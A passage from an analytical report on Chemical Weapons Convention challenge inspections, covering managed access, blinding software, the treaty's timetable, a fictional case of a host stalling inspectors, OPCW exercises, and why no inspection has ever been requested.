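The experts at Tucker's workshop were less enthusiastic about managed access than the British had been. According to the proceedings, people too often present it as a cure-all for the conflict between access and secrecy. Only the host asks for it, and it offers inspectors "few if any benefits". Inspectors naturally doubt the host's reasons and become suspicious when restrictions seem excessive.

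Managed access gives inspectors less than full access would, but at a nuclear weapons store the realistic alternative may be no access at all. The inspectors also have some bargaining power, because the host can use a technique only if they agree to it, and they can propose their own. At a pilot plant, for example, most of the team might wait at the door while one inspector walks through to check for prohibited activity. The objection about suspicion is harder to answer. Cooper hoped that random selective access would reduce suspicion, but the workshop's fictional case shows how the same technique could increase it.

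In that case, inspectors wanted to enter a research laboratory with 15 rooms on three floors. The host said that the building did confidential work for government agencies and that the inspectors could enter only five rooms, which both sides would pick at random by room number. The five rooms were empty and dimly lit, with fume hoods for handling dangerous chemicals. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a central hallway and asked to see it. The host refused, saying the random-selection rules allowed access only to the rooms already picked.

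Participants thought this was probably a misuse of the technique, even though the fictional inspectors had agreed to it. Random selection works best when the spaces look the same from outside and serve the same purpose, like a row of bunkers. Participants also thought it could be useful in nuclear weapons facilities, where a tour of every room would reveal how the manufacturing process works. The rooms of a research laboratory can differ greatly, so inspecting five may reveal very little about the other ten. If one room contained the violation, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of picking it.

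In refusing, the host also seems to have misread the treaty. Under Part X, random selective access means that the inspectors choose which buildings to enter. The same principle can apply inside a sensitive building, but the treaty does not call for a draw by room number. A host that uses the technique must still make every reasonable effort to show that the areas it kept closed are innocent. The inspectors could have accepted the five-room limit and still asked for other proof about the high-security area, such as a look through its door.

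Several participants proposed a remedy in which the inspectors would first walk through the whole building with the doors open, then choose five rooms for detailed inspection based on what they had seen. If the walk-through let them correctly rule out eight ordinary offices, they would choose five of the remaining seven rooms, and their chance of finding a single violation would rise from 33 to 71 per cent.

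But a walk-through would also weaken the host's protection, because it would give inspectors the overall picture that the British method was partly meant to deny them. The host would probably want time to cover things first, and a guilty host could use that time to make the room that matters look dull. If the inspectors then ruled that room out, they would have no chance of finding the violation. They could guard against this by making one or two of their five choices at random.

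A walk-through therefore seems right for an ordinary laboratory, where most rooms contain nothing very secret, but a host would find it much harder to accept in a building like the British component plant, where the layout itself was sensitive.

### Software that hides results

Inspectors may only need to know whether a tank has held nerve agent, but a full analysis of a sample from it could also reveal a company's recipe. Part X therefore lets a host limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or the products they break down into.

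The inspectors' main instrument is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the chemicals in a sample so that they come out one after another. The mass spectrometer then breaks up each chemical and records the masses of the fragments. The resulting pattern, or spectrum, helps identify the chemical. An analyst normally sees the spectra of everything in the sample.

American officials and many other governments saw this as a serious risk to business secrets, according to NIST, the US standards institute. From 1995, NIST scientist Steve Stein developed software that compares each chemical with a library of weapons agents and their ingredients and reports only the matches. The OPCW adopted the software after the treaty took effect. By 2014, its database contained more than 5,000 chemicals (Forman and Gregg, *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, 2014).

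Inspectors call this "blinding". Tucker describes five levels, each withholding more information than the last. At the fifth, the screen shows only whether the sample contains any of the weapons-related chemicals in Schedule 1, not which one.

An analyst who is given only a yes cannot see how good the match was. Forman and Gregg show the spectra of two closely related nerve agents, which have identical main features and differ only in small details. An analyst who can see the spectra can judge such a case and notice when an innocent chemical resembles a banned one. *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from the OPCW's laboratory, names false positives as part of the biggest challenge in this work because of their political consequences.

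A bare "no" is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the sample is clean, that the match fell just below the software's threshold, or that the instrument is not working.

In 1996, McGuire and Martin's *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* described unfinished masking software at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. The software compared samples with a library of about 70 spectra and reported a match only if the similarity score reached 0.750. It correctly identified the nerve agent VX in one soil sample that had been exposed to it.

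In another test, the researchers added three chemicals related to nerve agents to a liquid sample. An ordinary analysis found all three, but the masking software reported nothing. The three appeared only when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.150, which they said inspectors could not do in a real inspection. The instrument was working properly, but background noise had distorted the spectra. Analysts usually subtract such noise by hand, but they could not do so here because the software hid it.

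This was a prototype, and NIST says its own software can find very low concentrations of chemical agents in complex mixtures, so the test does not show how often OPCW inspectors would miss something. But it shows that checking the instrument with a standard mixture is not enough, because the problem can lie in the sample. It would be better to add a small, known amount of a listed chemical to part of the host's own sample and see whether the answer changes from no to yes.

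Blinding has two other limits. The software cannot report a chemical that is missing from its library, so a new kind of nerve agent would produce a negative result, and inspectors who suspected one would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. Also, not every instrument can hide its results. Forman and Gregg list four portable devices that were faster and easier to use than the main instrument but were not set up to work in restricted mode, so a host worried about its secrets might object to all four.

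As an alternative, the workshop proposed dropping the blinding and carrying out every analysis in front of the host. The host could then see what the inspectors were looking at and object if they recorded anything irrelevant, which Part X forbids them to keep. But inspectors could still remember a recipe they had seen, so a drug company might prefer the blinding software.

The two sides need to agree on the level of blinding early. Tucker notes that inspectors cannot easily change it on an instrument once they have started, and would have to bring a second instrument for a more detailed analysis. They can also analyse only about five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection, so a team that accepts the fifth level on the first day may use up most of them on results it cannot interpret.

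## How much delay and obstruction do the chemical treaty's rules allow?

A guilty host needs time to move evidence or clean it up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can have about five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and having to let them in. The time limits are in the convention's *Article IX* and Part X of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Most run from when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport.

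### The treaty's timetable

| Step | Limit | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | Within 12 hours | Council receives the request |
| OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before | Inspectors' planned landing |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours | Landing |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | Within 24 hours | Landing |
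| Host brings the inspectors to the perimeter | Within 36 hours | Landing |
| Talks about the perimeter end | Within 72 hours | Inspectors reach the perimeter |
| Host lets the inspectors in | Within 108 hours | Landing |
| Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to more time | After 84 hours | Entry |

Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, calculates in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), that a host can have about 120 hours before inspectors enter a site, counting 12 hours' notice and 108 hours after they land. At most sites it has already declared, the host has only 24 hours after the landing to bring inspectors to the perimeter and at most three more for the briefing, so they can be inside 27 hours after landing. The longest wait therefore applies to undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a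 weapons programme.

The host is unlikely to stop an inspection through the Council's vote. Asada describes the vote as a "red light" procedure, in which members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. If the requesting state and the accused state both sit on the 41-member Council, opponents need 31 of the other 39 votes, so nine absences would make blocking the inspection impossible. Tucker adds that many members' diplomats were based in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, within 12 hours. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the rule was a compromise between some developing countries, which wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should happen, and the United States and others, which wanted inspections to be automatic.

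The request may still warn the accused state early. If that state is on the Council, it sees the request at once, and if not, one of the Council's 41 delegations may tell it. The requesting state can make the warning less useful by leaving the site's location out of the request and giving the location to the OPCW just in time for the 12-hour notice. But if the accused state is breaking the treaty at only one site, it can guess where the inspectors are going.

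Consulting the other state before requesting an inspection can take far more time than the vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members "should, whenever possible" try to settle a concern by asking each other first, and a state has ten days to answer such a question. Participants at Tucker's workshop thought many governments would take an inspection request without prior consultation as a "slap in the face", but they also saw that a question could prompt a violator to remove evidence. Some developing countries argue that an inspection should be the last resort. Asada thinks the text does not support this view, since it preserves every member's right to request an inspection whether or not it has consulted first.

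### A fictional case, hour by hour

Tucker's 2002 tabletop exercise shows how a host could use these rules. In the scenario, the United States accuses the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon (D.I.R.E.) of making and storing chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 buildings. An American doctor has met a worker who spoke of "gas warfare agents". The Americans have intercepted a call about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

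| July 2002 | Event | Hours since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 7:45 | The United States delivers its request | 0 |
| 1 July, 13:00 | The Council meets and lacks the votes to stop the inspection | 5 |
| 2 July, 4:00 | The OPCW notifies D.I.R.E. | 20 |
| 2 July, 17:00 | Four inspectors and the American observer land | 33 |
| 3 July, 9:00 | D.I.R.E. proposes a larger perimeter | 49 |
| 3 July, 21:00 | The equipment check ends and D.I.R.E. agrees the perimeter | 61 |
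| 4 July, 2:00 | The inspectors reach the site | 66 |
| 4 July, 5:00 | The briefing ends | 69 |
| 7 July, 5:00 | The inspectors enter | 141 |
| 10 July, 17:00 | The 84 hours run out | 225 |

D.I.R.E. kept to every time limit. It brought the inspectors to the perimeter 33 hours after the first landing, three hours before the deadline, and let them in exactly 108 hours after the landing. The inspectors spent more than half of the 141 hours waiting outside the fence. For the last 72 hours of that wait, the two sides had already agreed the perimeter and finished the briefing.

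The treaty also requires the host to give access "as soon as possible", which D.I.R.E. did not do. But governments disagree about how much that phrase adds. The US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right of the host, a view that Tucker calls controversial.

### Delays at the airport

The first delay came from the airlines, which had too few seats for all 30 inspectors to travel together, so the team arrived on four flights over about 26 hours. D.I.R.E. took advantage of this by keeping the first four inspectors at the airport until everyone had landed, which the treaty allows. The site was five hours away by road, so a cooperative host could have had those four watching the gates by about 22:00 on 2 July, 28 hours before the full team got there.

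Participants at Tucker's workshop recommended an advance team with one person for each entrance and one extra. Chamberlain had four gates, so the scenario's team was one person short. The host could have kept even a larger team at the airport, but sending a team early is still worthwhile because the countdown to entry begins when it lands. D.I.R.E. counted its 108 hours from the first landing. If the inspectors had waited to arrive together, they would have entered about a day later.

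D.I.R.E. also insisted on examining the equipment, which weighed six tonnes. A host can take four to six hours to check the maker and model number of every item. The equipment in the scenario did not arrive until the afternoon of 3 July, so the check ran into the evening. If it had come with the advance team, D.I.R.E. could have finished the check that night and would have had one less reason to keep the inspectors at the airport.

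### A larger perimeter

The requesting state draws the first perimeter. The line must run at least ten metres outside any building, partly so that nobody can force entry to one by drawing the line along its walls. The host can propose a different line, but it must contain the whole requested area and "should" stay close to it. The U.S. government interprets "should" to mean that the host can ultimately draw the line anywhere, as long as the requested area is inside.

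If inspectors and the host still disagree about the perimeter after 72 hours at the site, the host's proposed perimeter becomes final. Inspectors who hold out for a better one therefore risk negotiating for three days and still having to accept the host's.

Tucker describes two ways a host could benefit from a seemingly generous offer of a larger area. The inspectors have to wait further from the sensitive buildings, and the host has more places to put things it has removed from those buildings. A larger perimeter probably also makes samples less useful. While they wait, inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, and they are less likely to find traces of a chemical if that strip is far from the buildings.

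D.I.R.E.'s line put part of that strip on a public highway and a railway. This could be obstruction, but a host might have an innocent reason for it. The U.S. government notes that drawing the line on public property can avoid constitutional problems that could arise if inspectors worked on private land.

Inspectors usually do best to accept a tolerable perimeter quickly. OPCW headquarters took an hour to accept D.I.R.E.'s proposal with one change, which moved the perimeter to the other bank of a river. D.I.R.E. took 11 hours to agree. The inspectors gave up little, because they kept their right to enter the requested area within 108 hours and could also inspect the land that D.I.R.E. had added. Accepting a much larger site works if inspectors know which buildings they want to see. If their information is vague, 84 hours may not be enough to search it.

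### What can leave while the inspectors wait

A long wait matters more because things can leave the site in the meantime. The host must start recording every departing vehicle, for example in a log or on video, no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. The inspectors take over exit monitoring when they reach the perimeter. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, so the treaty allows a full day in which nobody has to record departures.

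In the D.I.R.E. scenario, that gap lasted 25 hours. For the next 21 hours, only the host had to keep records. Asada, in Thakur and Haru's book, calls the host's monitoring "utterly meaningless" if the host is hiding a violation, and the OPCW didn't trust it either. Host monitoring could still be useful when the government is honest but a private company on its territory is not, because the government then has to watch a plant it does not control.

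The inspectors' own monitoring has gaps too. They may not search people entering or leaving, vehicles entering, or private cars leaving. The U.S. government takes "personal passenger vehicles" to include individuals' small trucks and camper vans. It attributes the exemption to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches. American negotiators also insisted that the treaty give inspectors a right to inspect "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles", so that inspectors could not demand to look inside every lorry.

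These gaps affected one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, which took place during a shift change, when dozens of vehicles were leaving. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was sensible, since production equipment and large stocks of chemicals do not fit easily into a car, but documents and small containers could still have left that way. Chamberlain had about 600 workers, so a manager hiding a violation there would have had many cars available for removing such items.

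Inspectors can still film and log the cars they may not search. They can go to any part of the perimeter under escort to check for other exits, and may use sensors if the host agrees. In the scenario, they posted two people at each active gate and others on a road bridge overlooking the fence along the river.

The gaps are more serious if inspectors need to find small violations. According to Asada, some negotiators considered about a tonne of chemical agent to be a militarily significant amount. Moving that much would probably take several cars and drivers. But the treaty forbids weapons in any quantity, and Asada points out that terrorists could do serious harm with far less.

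### Why a host might need the time

An honest host may have good reasons to take several days. According to Tucker, it may have to find out who owns the site, look for a usable map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The careful site preparation that Walker recommended after the British trials also takes time, and it takes longest at an undeclared site because the staff there have probably never received inspectors. So the longer limit for undeclared sites has a justification, although it also helps a government that is hiding weapons there.

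Asada cites the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who thought the 120-hour wait was less of a problem than it seemed, because modern instruments can detect traces of a chemical agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If so, a host that scrubs its equipment during the wait may gain very little, provided the inspectors can reach the right vessel. The argument is much weaker for sealed shells, which the host might remove by lorry without contaminating anything, and it does not apply to paperwork.

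D.I.R.E. had little need for the full 108 hours. The state owned Chamberlain, so officials did not have to find its owner, and they proposed a detailed perimeter 16 hours after the first landing. They may have needed time to prepare the laboratory that did confidential government work, but the treaty did not require them to explain the delay. The inspectors' main remedy was to record the delay in their report, which has to assess the host's cooperation.

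D.I.R.E. also used the wait to ask for the inspection plan. The treaty entitles a host to see an initial plan that names the areas the inspectors want to enter, so a team that lists every target three days early shows a guilty host where to remove evidence. Participants at Tucker's workshop suggested that the plan list specific buildings for the first day and give only a general outline for the rest.

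A host can also use the briefing to obstruct inspectors. D.I.R.E. held its briefing at three in the morning, an hour after the inspectors had finished a five-hour drive, and spent half of it on safety. The treaty requires a map and a description of the site, but a host can meet that requirement while revealing very little. Tucker reports that in real exercises, some of the worst briefings were at US military sites, where the hosts tended to be as uninformative as possible.

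### Obstruction inside the fence

The inspectors entered Chamberlain at 5:00 on a Sunday. Most of the complex operated only five days a week, so the inspectors did not discover until Monday morning that D.I.R.E. had told all the workers to stay at home, leaving only the manager. By then they had used more than a quarter of their 84 hours.

D.I.R.E. said that an empty site gave the inspectors more freedom to move and let D.I.R.E. close all the gates but one. Both points were true, but the inspectors also lost the chance to question the workers, some of whom might have said something careless. The inspectors could have guarded against this at the airport by asking for an organisation chart and naming the managers they wanted to interview. The treaty also requires the host to tell them during the briefing which staff and records will be available, so they could have objected then, three days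 before they went in.

With the staff gone, nobody could find the keys to several buildings. A host can use up inspectors' time this way without refusing them anything. The best response is to leave someone at the door and work elsewhere until the keys turn up. Participants in Tucker's workshop already expected inspectors to post small groups at important buildings, and the scenario's equipment list included seals, which could show whether anyone had opened a door in the meantime.

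On Tuesday, D.I.R.E. limited the inspectors to five of the research laboratory's 15 rooms. On Wednesday, the last day, it refused to let them sample drums of what looked like chemical waste. It offered waste water from the treatment plant instead, and insisted on blinding software. The tests found no Schedule 1 chemicals, but this was weak evidence about the drums, because the treatment plant also handled waste from other factories in the area, which would have diluted anything from Chamberlain.

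The inspectors should have asked to sample the drums sooner. Tucker advises taking samples at least 48 hours before the end of an inspection if the results are to be ready on site. That deadline was 17:00 on Monday, two days before D.I.R.E.'s refusal. The inspectors were also instructed to use X-rays or similar instruments on any container they could not sample. This might not have identified the contents, but it could have shown whether it was worth arguing longer over the drums.

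### The observer and the press

D.I.R.E. let the American observer come but kept him apart from the inspectors. At the airport hotel, his room was on the fifth floor and theirs were on the third, and an official in the lift stopped them from visiting each other. A host has some reason to be careful, because the observer works for the accusing government and is not bound by the inspectors' duty to protect secrets.

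In a British practice challenge inspection, a particularly energetic person played the observer and was given a list of intelligence to gather. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused the host of concealing essential information.

The host had stopped the spying, but it had also given the accusing side a persuasive story to tell. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host decides how much of the site the observer sees, but it must give the observer a way to contact their embassy, and the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. The workshop concluded that a host should let the observer see enough to confirm that the inspectors did a thorough job. That seems wise, because an observer who has seen nothing cannot vouch for an innocent host.

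D.I.R.E. used the press more effectively than the OPCW. It held daily briefings at which it called the inspection frivolous, abusive and harmful to its economy, while the OPCW issued a short statement that did not name the country. Inspectors cannot easily reply, because they need permission from both the host and the Director-General to speak publicly. Participants in the workshop wanted each team to include a senior press adviser. But the OPCW could not add one in response to press coverage, because the adviser would have to be on its list of approved inspectors and assistants beforehand.

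The briefings also helped D.I.R.E. prepare a claim against the United States. After the inspection, it demanded expenses, lost profits and punitive damages, although it had sent the workforce home itself. The treaty allows at most a contribution to the costs, and only if a two-thirds majority of the Council finds the inspection request abusive.

### Owners who say no

The owner of a site may refuse to let inspectors in even when the government wants to admit them. In the United States, officials would then have to get a criminal warrant stating where they want to go and why. If a site has three owners and all of them refuse, officials need three warrants, and the 108 hours keep running while they apply.

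British law gives owners much less room to delay or refuse an inspection. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a minister authorises the inspectors to enter, and police officers may use reasonable force to help. Until the inspection is over, no court may question the authorisation or delay the inspectors, and anyone who wilfully obstructs them can be fined. In Japan, by contrast, the government relies on the threat of a fine, so a determined owner could pay it and keep the inspectors out.

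The treaty allows for these differences. The host must give the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and searches. According to Asada in Thakur and Haru's book, the United States insisted on this clause, and a government that fails to get a warrant in time would not be breaking the treaty. It would still have to try to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way. The treaty forbids governments to use the clause to hide a violation, but Asada doubts this safeguard would work. Inspectors who were denied entry would have no quick way to tell whether the constitutional problem was real.

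A 1998 American law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty gives no state that right, so Asada concludes that the United States would violate the treaty if a president used this power.

### What a refusal means

Even without a legal right to refuse, a violator may prefer refusing to being caught. Participants at Tucker's workshop thought a guilty government would almost certainly not let inspectors into a building that held filled chemical weapons, because the political cost of refusing would be lower than the cost of exposure. The choice can be written as a simple comparison. A violator does better by refusing when:

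cost of refusing < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

If being caught would harm a violator five times as much as refusing access, it does better to refuse whenever the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. That chance is close to 100 per cent for the room with the weapons in it, but may be much lower for the site as a whole. So the violator may do best to accept the inspection, use all the time the rules allow and refuse access to that one room.

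An innocent host with other secrets may also refuse access to the same room, so a refusal is evidence of a violation but not proof. If, for illustration, 60 per cent of violators and 30 per cent of innocent hosts would refuse, inspectors who began with an even chance of guilt should raise their estimate to 67 per cent after a refusal. The alternatives a host offers may tell them more. An innocent host can often allow a look through the door or produce a delivery record, so a host that rejects every alternative is harder to believe.

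The treaty does not settle who decides what a refusal means. The Council must "address" any concern that a state has broken the rules, and the U.S. government describes this word as another compromise. Some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States and others wanted each government to judge for itself. The inspectors' account of what the host refused, and what it offered instead, is therefore important evidence for governments making their own judgments.

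The inspectors in the scenario had some access to every building at Chamberlain, but they left with unanswered questions and no chemical evidence. Workshop participants thought real inspectors should expect roughly the same result. Inspectors could realistically hope to find at most a "whiff of cordite", meaning suspicious signs rather than proof. Participants therefore advised the requesting state to say from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern, not to catch the host violating the treaty. Otherwise a host that had stalled for five days could present the lack of proof as a finding of innocence, as D.I.R.E. did when its deputy foreign minister addressed the Council.

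## What have OPCW exercises shown, and what can exercises not show?

The OPCW's inspectors have never carried out a real challenge inspection, but they have practised at air bases, depots and a factory. Those exercises exposed practical faults that would probably not have come up in a tabletop discussion. They show much less about how inspectors would cope with a government that wanted them to fail.

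### Twelve exercises in five years

For the treaty's first review conference, OPCW staff listed the early exercises in the *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The list gives places, dates and numbers of participants, but almost nothing about scenarios or results.

| Date | Place | Type | OPCW participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | RAF Valley, UK | Mock inspection | 10 |
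| 1999 | The Hague | Call-out drill | 154 |
| June 1999 | Royal School of Artillery, Larkhill, UK | Mock inspection | 3 |
| September 1999 | Wassenaar, Netherlands | Mock inspection, military field exercise | 42 |
| October 1999 | São Paulo, Brazil | Mock inspection, industrial plant | 10 |
| June 2000 | Culdrose naval air base, UK | Mock inspection | 3 |
| 2001 | The Hague | Call-out drill | 30 |
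| April 2001 | Washington, US | Tabletop | 4 |
| June 2001 | RAF Stafford, UK | Mock inspection | 4 |
| July 2001 | Naval weapons centre, Maryland, US | Exercise on site | 10 |
| June 2002 | Marchwood military depot, UK | Mock inspection | 3 |
| October 2002 | Coevorden, Netherlands | Joint Dutch–British mock inspection | 29 |

A call-out drill tests whether the organisation can reach its people and assemble a team at short notice. The 1999 drill involved 154 inspectors and other staff, but the OPCW did not publish how long they took to assemble.

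The median team size for the nine exercises held at a site is ten. Tucker wrote in 2002 that trial inspections had all used teams of roughly that size, but Wassenaar was an exception, and two months later Coevorden became another. Four of the five British exercises included only three or four people from the OPCW, so the British government presumably supplied most of each team. Exercises like these give a few inspectors useful experience, but they hardly test whether the OPCW can deploy and run a full team.

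The best-documented exercise took place in São Paulo, Brazil. The inspectors were able to collect and analyse samples on site with their own approved equipment in the short time they had, but they had more trouble communicating with the host. Some spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and according to Tucker they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard.

That figure is probably an estimate rather than a measurement, but it understates the problem, because an inspector has to understand both of two conflicting statements to notice the contradiction. If inspectors miss a quarter of all statements at random, they will understand both only 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). In 2003 the OPCW had no interpreters of its own to send, so it relied on inspectors who knew the language or on interpreters from the host. Translation software could now help inspectors understand much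 of what they would otherwise miss, if the host let them bring it in.

Trials also revealed delays in sending samples to outside laboratories, which inspectors have to do when they cannot finish an analysis on site. In one trial, a sample was stuck at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months. The OPCW then developed a new procedure, in which its staff travelled with the samples, and tested it in January and February 2003. The samples reached two laboratories and the results came back, but the whole process took longer than the 20 days the OPCW had hoped for.

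### Fifty people and several tonnes of equipment

In 2003, the OPCW expected that a challenge inspection could require moving up to 50 people and several tonnes of equipment at short notice. It could get the equipment ready in less than 24 hours. Transporting it was harder, because some instruments contain radioactive sources and count as dangerous goods. On routine inspections, national transport rules had often stopped such items from reaching the site in time.

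Cooper had named neutron activation analysis as a way to identify the contents of a sealed munition. But inspectors could not use the OPCW's neutron device properly, and the organisation returned it to the manufacturer.

Member governments are also supposed to make some arrangements in advance so that inspectors don't lose days to paperwork. The OPCW reported on these arrangements in 2003 and again in its 2022 and 2025 reports, both titled *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*.

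| Arrangement | 2002–03 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 100 of 151 states | 135 of 193 | 144 of 193 |
| Point of entry named | 98 of 147 | 138 of 193 | 142 of 193 |
| Standing clearance for special flights | 79 of 147 | 72 of 193 | 66 of 193 |

Progress on visas and points of entry has been slow, and the share of states with a standing flight clearance has fallen from 54 to 34 per cent. The real decline may be smaller, because the OPCW may have counted clearances differently in 2002. By 2025, another 28 states had also told the OPCW how to speed up a clearance. A government that neglects this paperwork can still delay an inspection without meaning to.

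Keeping experienced staff has been difficult too. The number of OPCW inspectors fell from 205 at the end of 1998 to 173 four years later, and by then some specialists trained to examine munitions without opening them had left. Inspectors can normally serve no more than seven years. In 2022, the OPCW said that fewer applicants had any experience of chemical weapons. Since November 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably improved its work.

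By 2022 the OPCW was concentrating on small, well-trained teams. In May 2025, for instance, 13 inspectors in Slovakia practised reconnaissance, sampling and chain of custody (an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped or altered a sample) with live chemical agents. Another 18 took a negotiation course with role-play. A challenge inspection would need these skills, but neither the 2022 nor the 2025 update describes a rehearsal on the scale of Wassenaar.

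A compact team is easier to fly in, but it may be too small for the site. Tucker's workshop assumed that each inspector would inspect for eight hours a day and that the team would watch the gates around the clock. Its fictional site had four gates, so posting two people at each would take 24 inspectors (4 gates × 2 people × 3 shifts). A team of 30 would have six left for about 50 buildings, or two at a time. A team of ten could not keep even one person at each gate around the clock, because that would take 12. It would have to persuade the host to close some gates, or use seals and cameras instead of people.

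The OPCW has been more confident than this record justifies. In a 2003 paper, it was sure that it could fulfil the aims of any challenge inspection once its team reached the site. But in the same paper it said that it was too early to judge how the treaty's elaborate perimeter rules would work in practice, because it had tried them only in exercises.

### Almost thirty years without a request

The OPCW reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, or an investigation of an alleged chemical attack, for which the treaty has a separate procedure. No challenge request had become public by the end of November 2026.

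Governments have suspected violations, but they have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. One is that the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own, perhaps naming one of the accuser's most sensitive bases. The governments with the best intelligence tend to have many such bases.

A government requesting a challenge inspection must also decide how much evidence to reveal. The treaty requires only a "concern" about compliance and sets no standard of proof, so the government cannot know how much will persuade other states to take its request seriously. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected information given to the Executive Council to leak, because diplomats pass it on to their capitals. But inspectors need precise information to know where to look, so the government may have to choose between protecting its sources and helping the inspection succeed.

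Requesting a challenge inspection also has political drawbacks for the accuser. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained in January 2002 that some states wrongly portrayed such inspections as an abuse of power. The accuser would face these drawbacks for an inspection that was unlikely to produce proof.

Recent events in Sudan show that secret sources are only part of the explanation. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions in June. The United States made the finding under its own law and did not need an inspection to act on it.

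In September 2026 the Washington Post published material that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said only access to sites and witnesses could settle the matter. Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

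A state accusing Sudan could now cite newspaper reporting instead of its own intelligence. But Sudan is at war, so inspectors might not be able to reach the sites safely. Sudan also keeps its seat on the Executive Council until May 2027, so it would see any inspection request immediately.

Governments have used gentler methods instead. By July 2025 Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent Sudan formal questions under Article IX, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that the OPCW's head said in November 2026 that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports of a stockpile.

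The same thing happened with Russia. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom submitted a joint request for clarification on 5 March 2026, and Russia answered on 13 March, within the ten days the treaty allows. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records the exchange. A request for clarification demands little of the accuser, but the accused state can answer it without letting inspectors into any site.

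### Other routes into Syria

Syria is the most important case in which OPCW members used other methods. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which inspectors were thought to have eliminated by 2016. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had broken the treaty and used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

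The investigators worked under special arrangements, not as challenge inspectors. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Such missions can establish facts without one state formally challenging another, so governments have had less need for a challenge inspection.

Real OPCW missions have been slower than the treaty's timetable for challenge inspections. After a suspected gas attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, OPCW experts took a week to reach the country and another week to enter the town, according to a press report in IDSA's *CBW News* (2018). By then people were asking whether enough evidence remained. A country hosting a challenge inspection must let inspectors into the site within four and a half days of their landing. But Douma had only recently changed hands in a war, so a challenge inspection might have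 missed the treaty's deadlines there too.

The special missions were also less successful at finding hidden weapons than at investigating attacks. Syria withheld information about its original declaration and refused a visa to a member of the team checking it, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Washington Accuses Damascus of Retaining Hidden Chemical Weapons Stockpile*. Members tried for about a decade to bring Syria into compliance but failed.

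After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, chemical weapons experts who had worked for him told the OPCW in August 2025 about a military site holding undeclared items. The OPCW reported that inspectors visited the site in January 2026, after postponing the trip for security reasons. Even with a cooperative government and inside information, they took about five months to get there.

A challenge inspection might have exposed these items years earlier, but the requesting state would first have had to know where to send the inspectors. Assad's government could also have refused to let them in, as it refused the visa.

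### Does an unused inspection still deter?

In 2022 the OPCW called challenge inspections "key deterrent elements" of the treaty. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to allow for inspectors arriving at short notice, and it cannot count on the Council to stop them. That risk may persuade it to keep its programme small or not to start one. If so, challenge inspections could be useful even though nobody has requested one, but nobody could observe the violations they prevented.

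The opposing view, which some officials already held in 2002, is that a threat nobody carries out stops being credible. A simple calculation gives an idea of how small the threat may look to a violator. If requests arrive at random at a steady average rate:

chance of no requests = e^(−rate × years)

If states requested a challenge inspection once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing no requests between April 1997 and November 2026 would be about 5 per cent. The true rate was therefore probably lower. If requests were spread evenly over ten suspected states, each state would face at most about a 1 per cent chance a year of being the target of one. The chance that a state would be both inspected and found in violation is lower still.

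A large plant that satellites could photograph would run a greater risk than this average. Governments might also be more willing to send inspectors to a plant than to a war zone. The procedure therefore probably still deters large, long-lasting programmes, but there is little reason to think it deters small ones. It did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty. The OPCW observed in 2025 that negotiators had designed the procedure for a different political environment. This record is one argument for proposals to trigger inspections automatically under an AI agreement.

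### What a willing host leaves out

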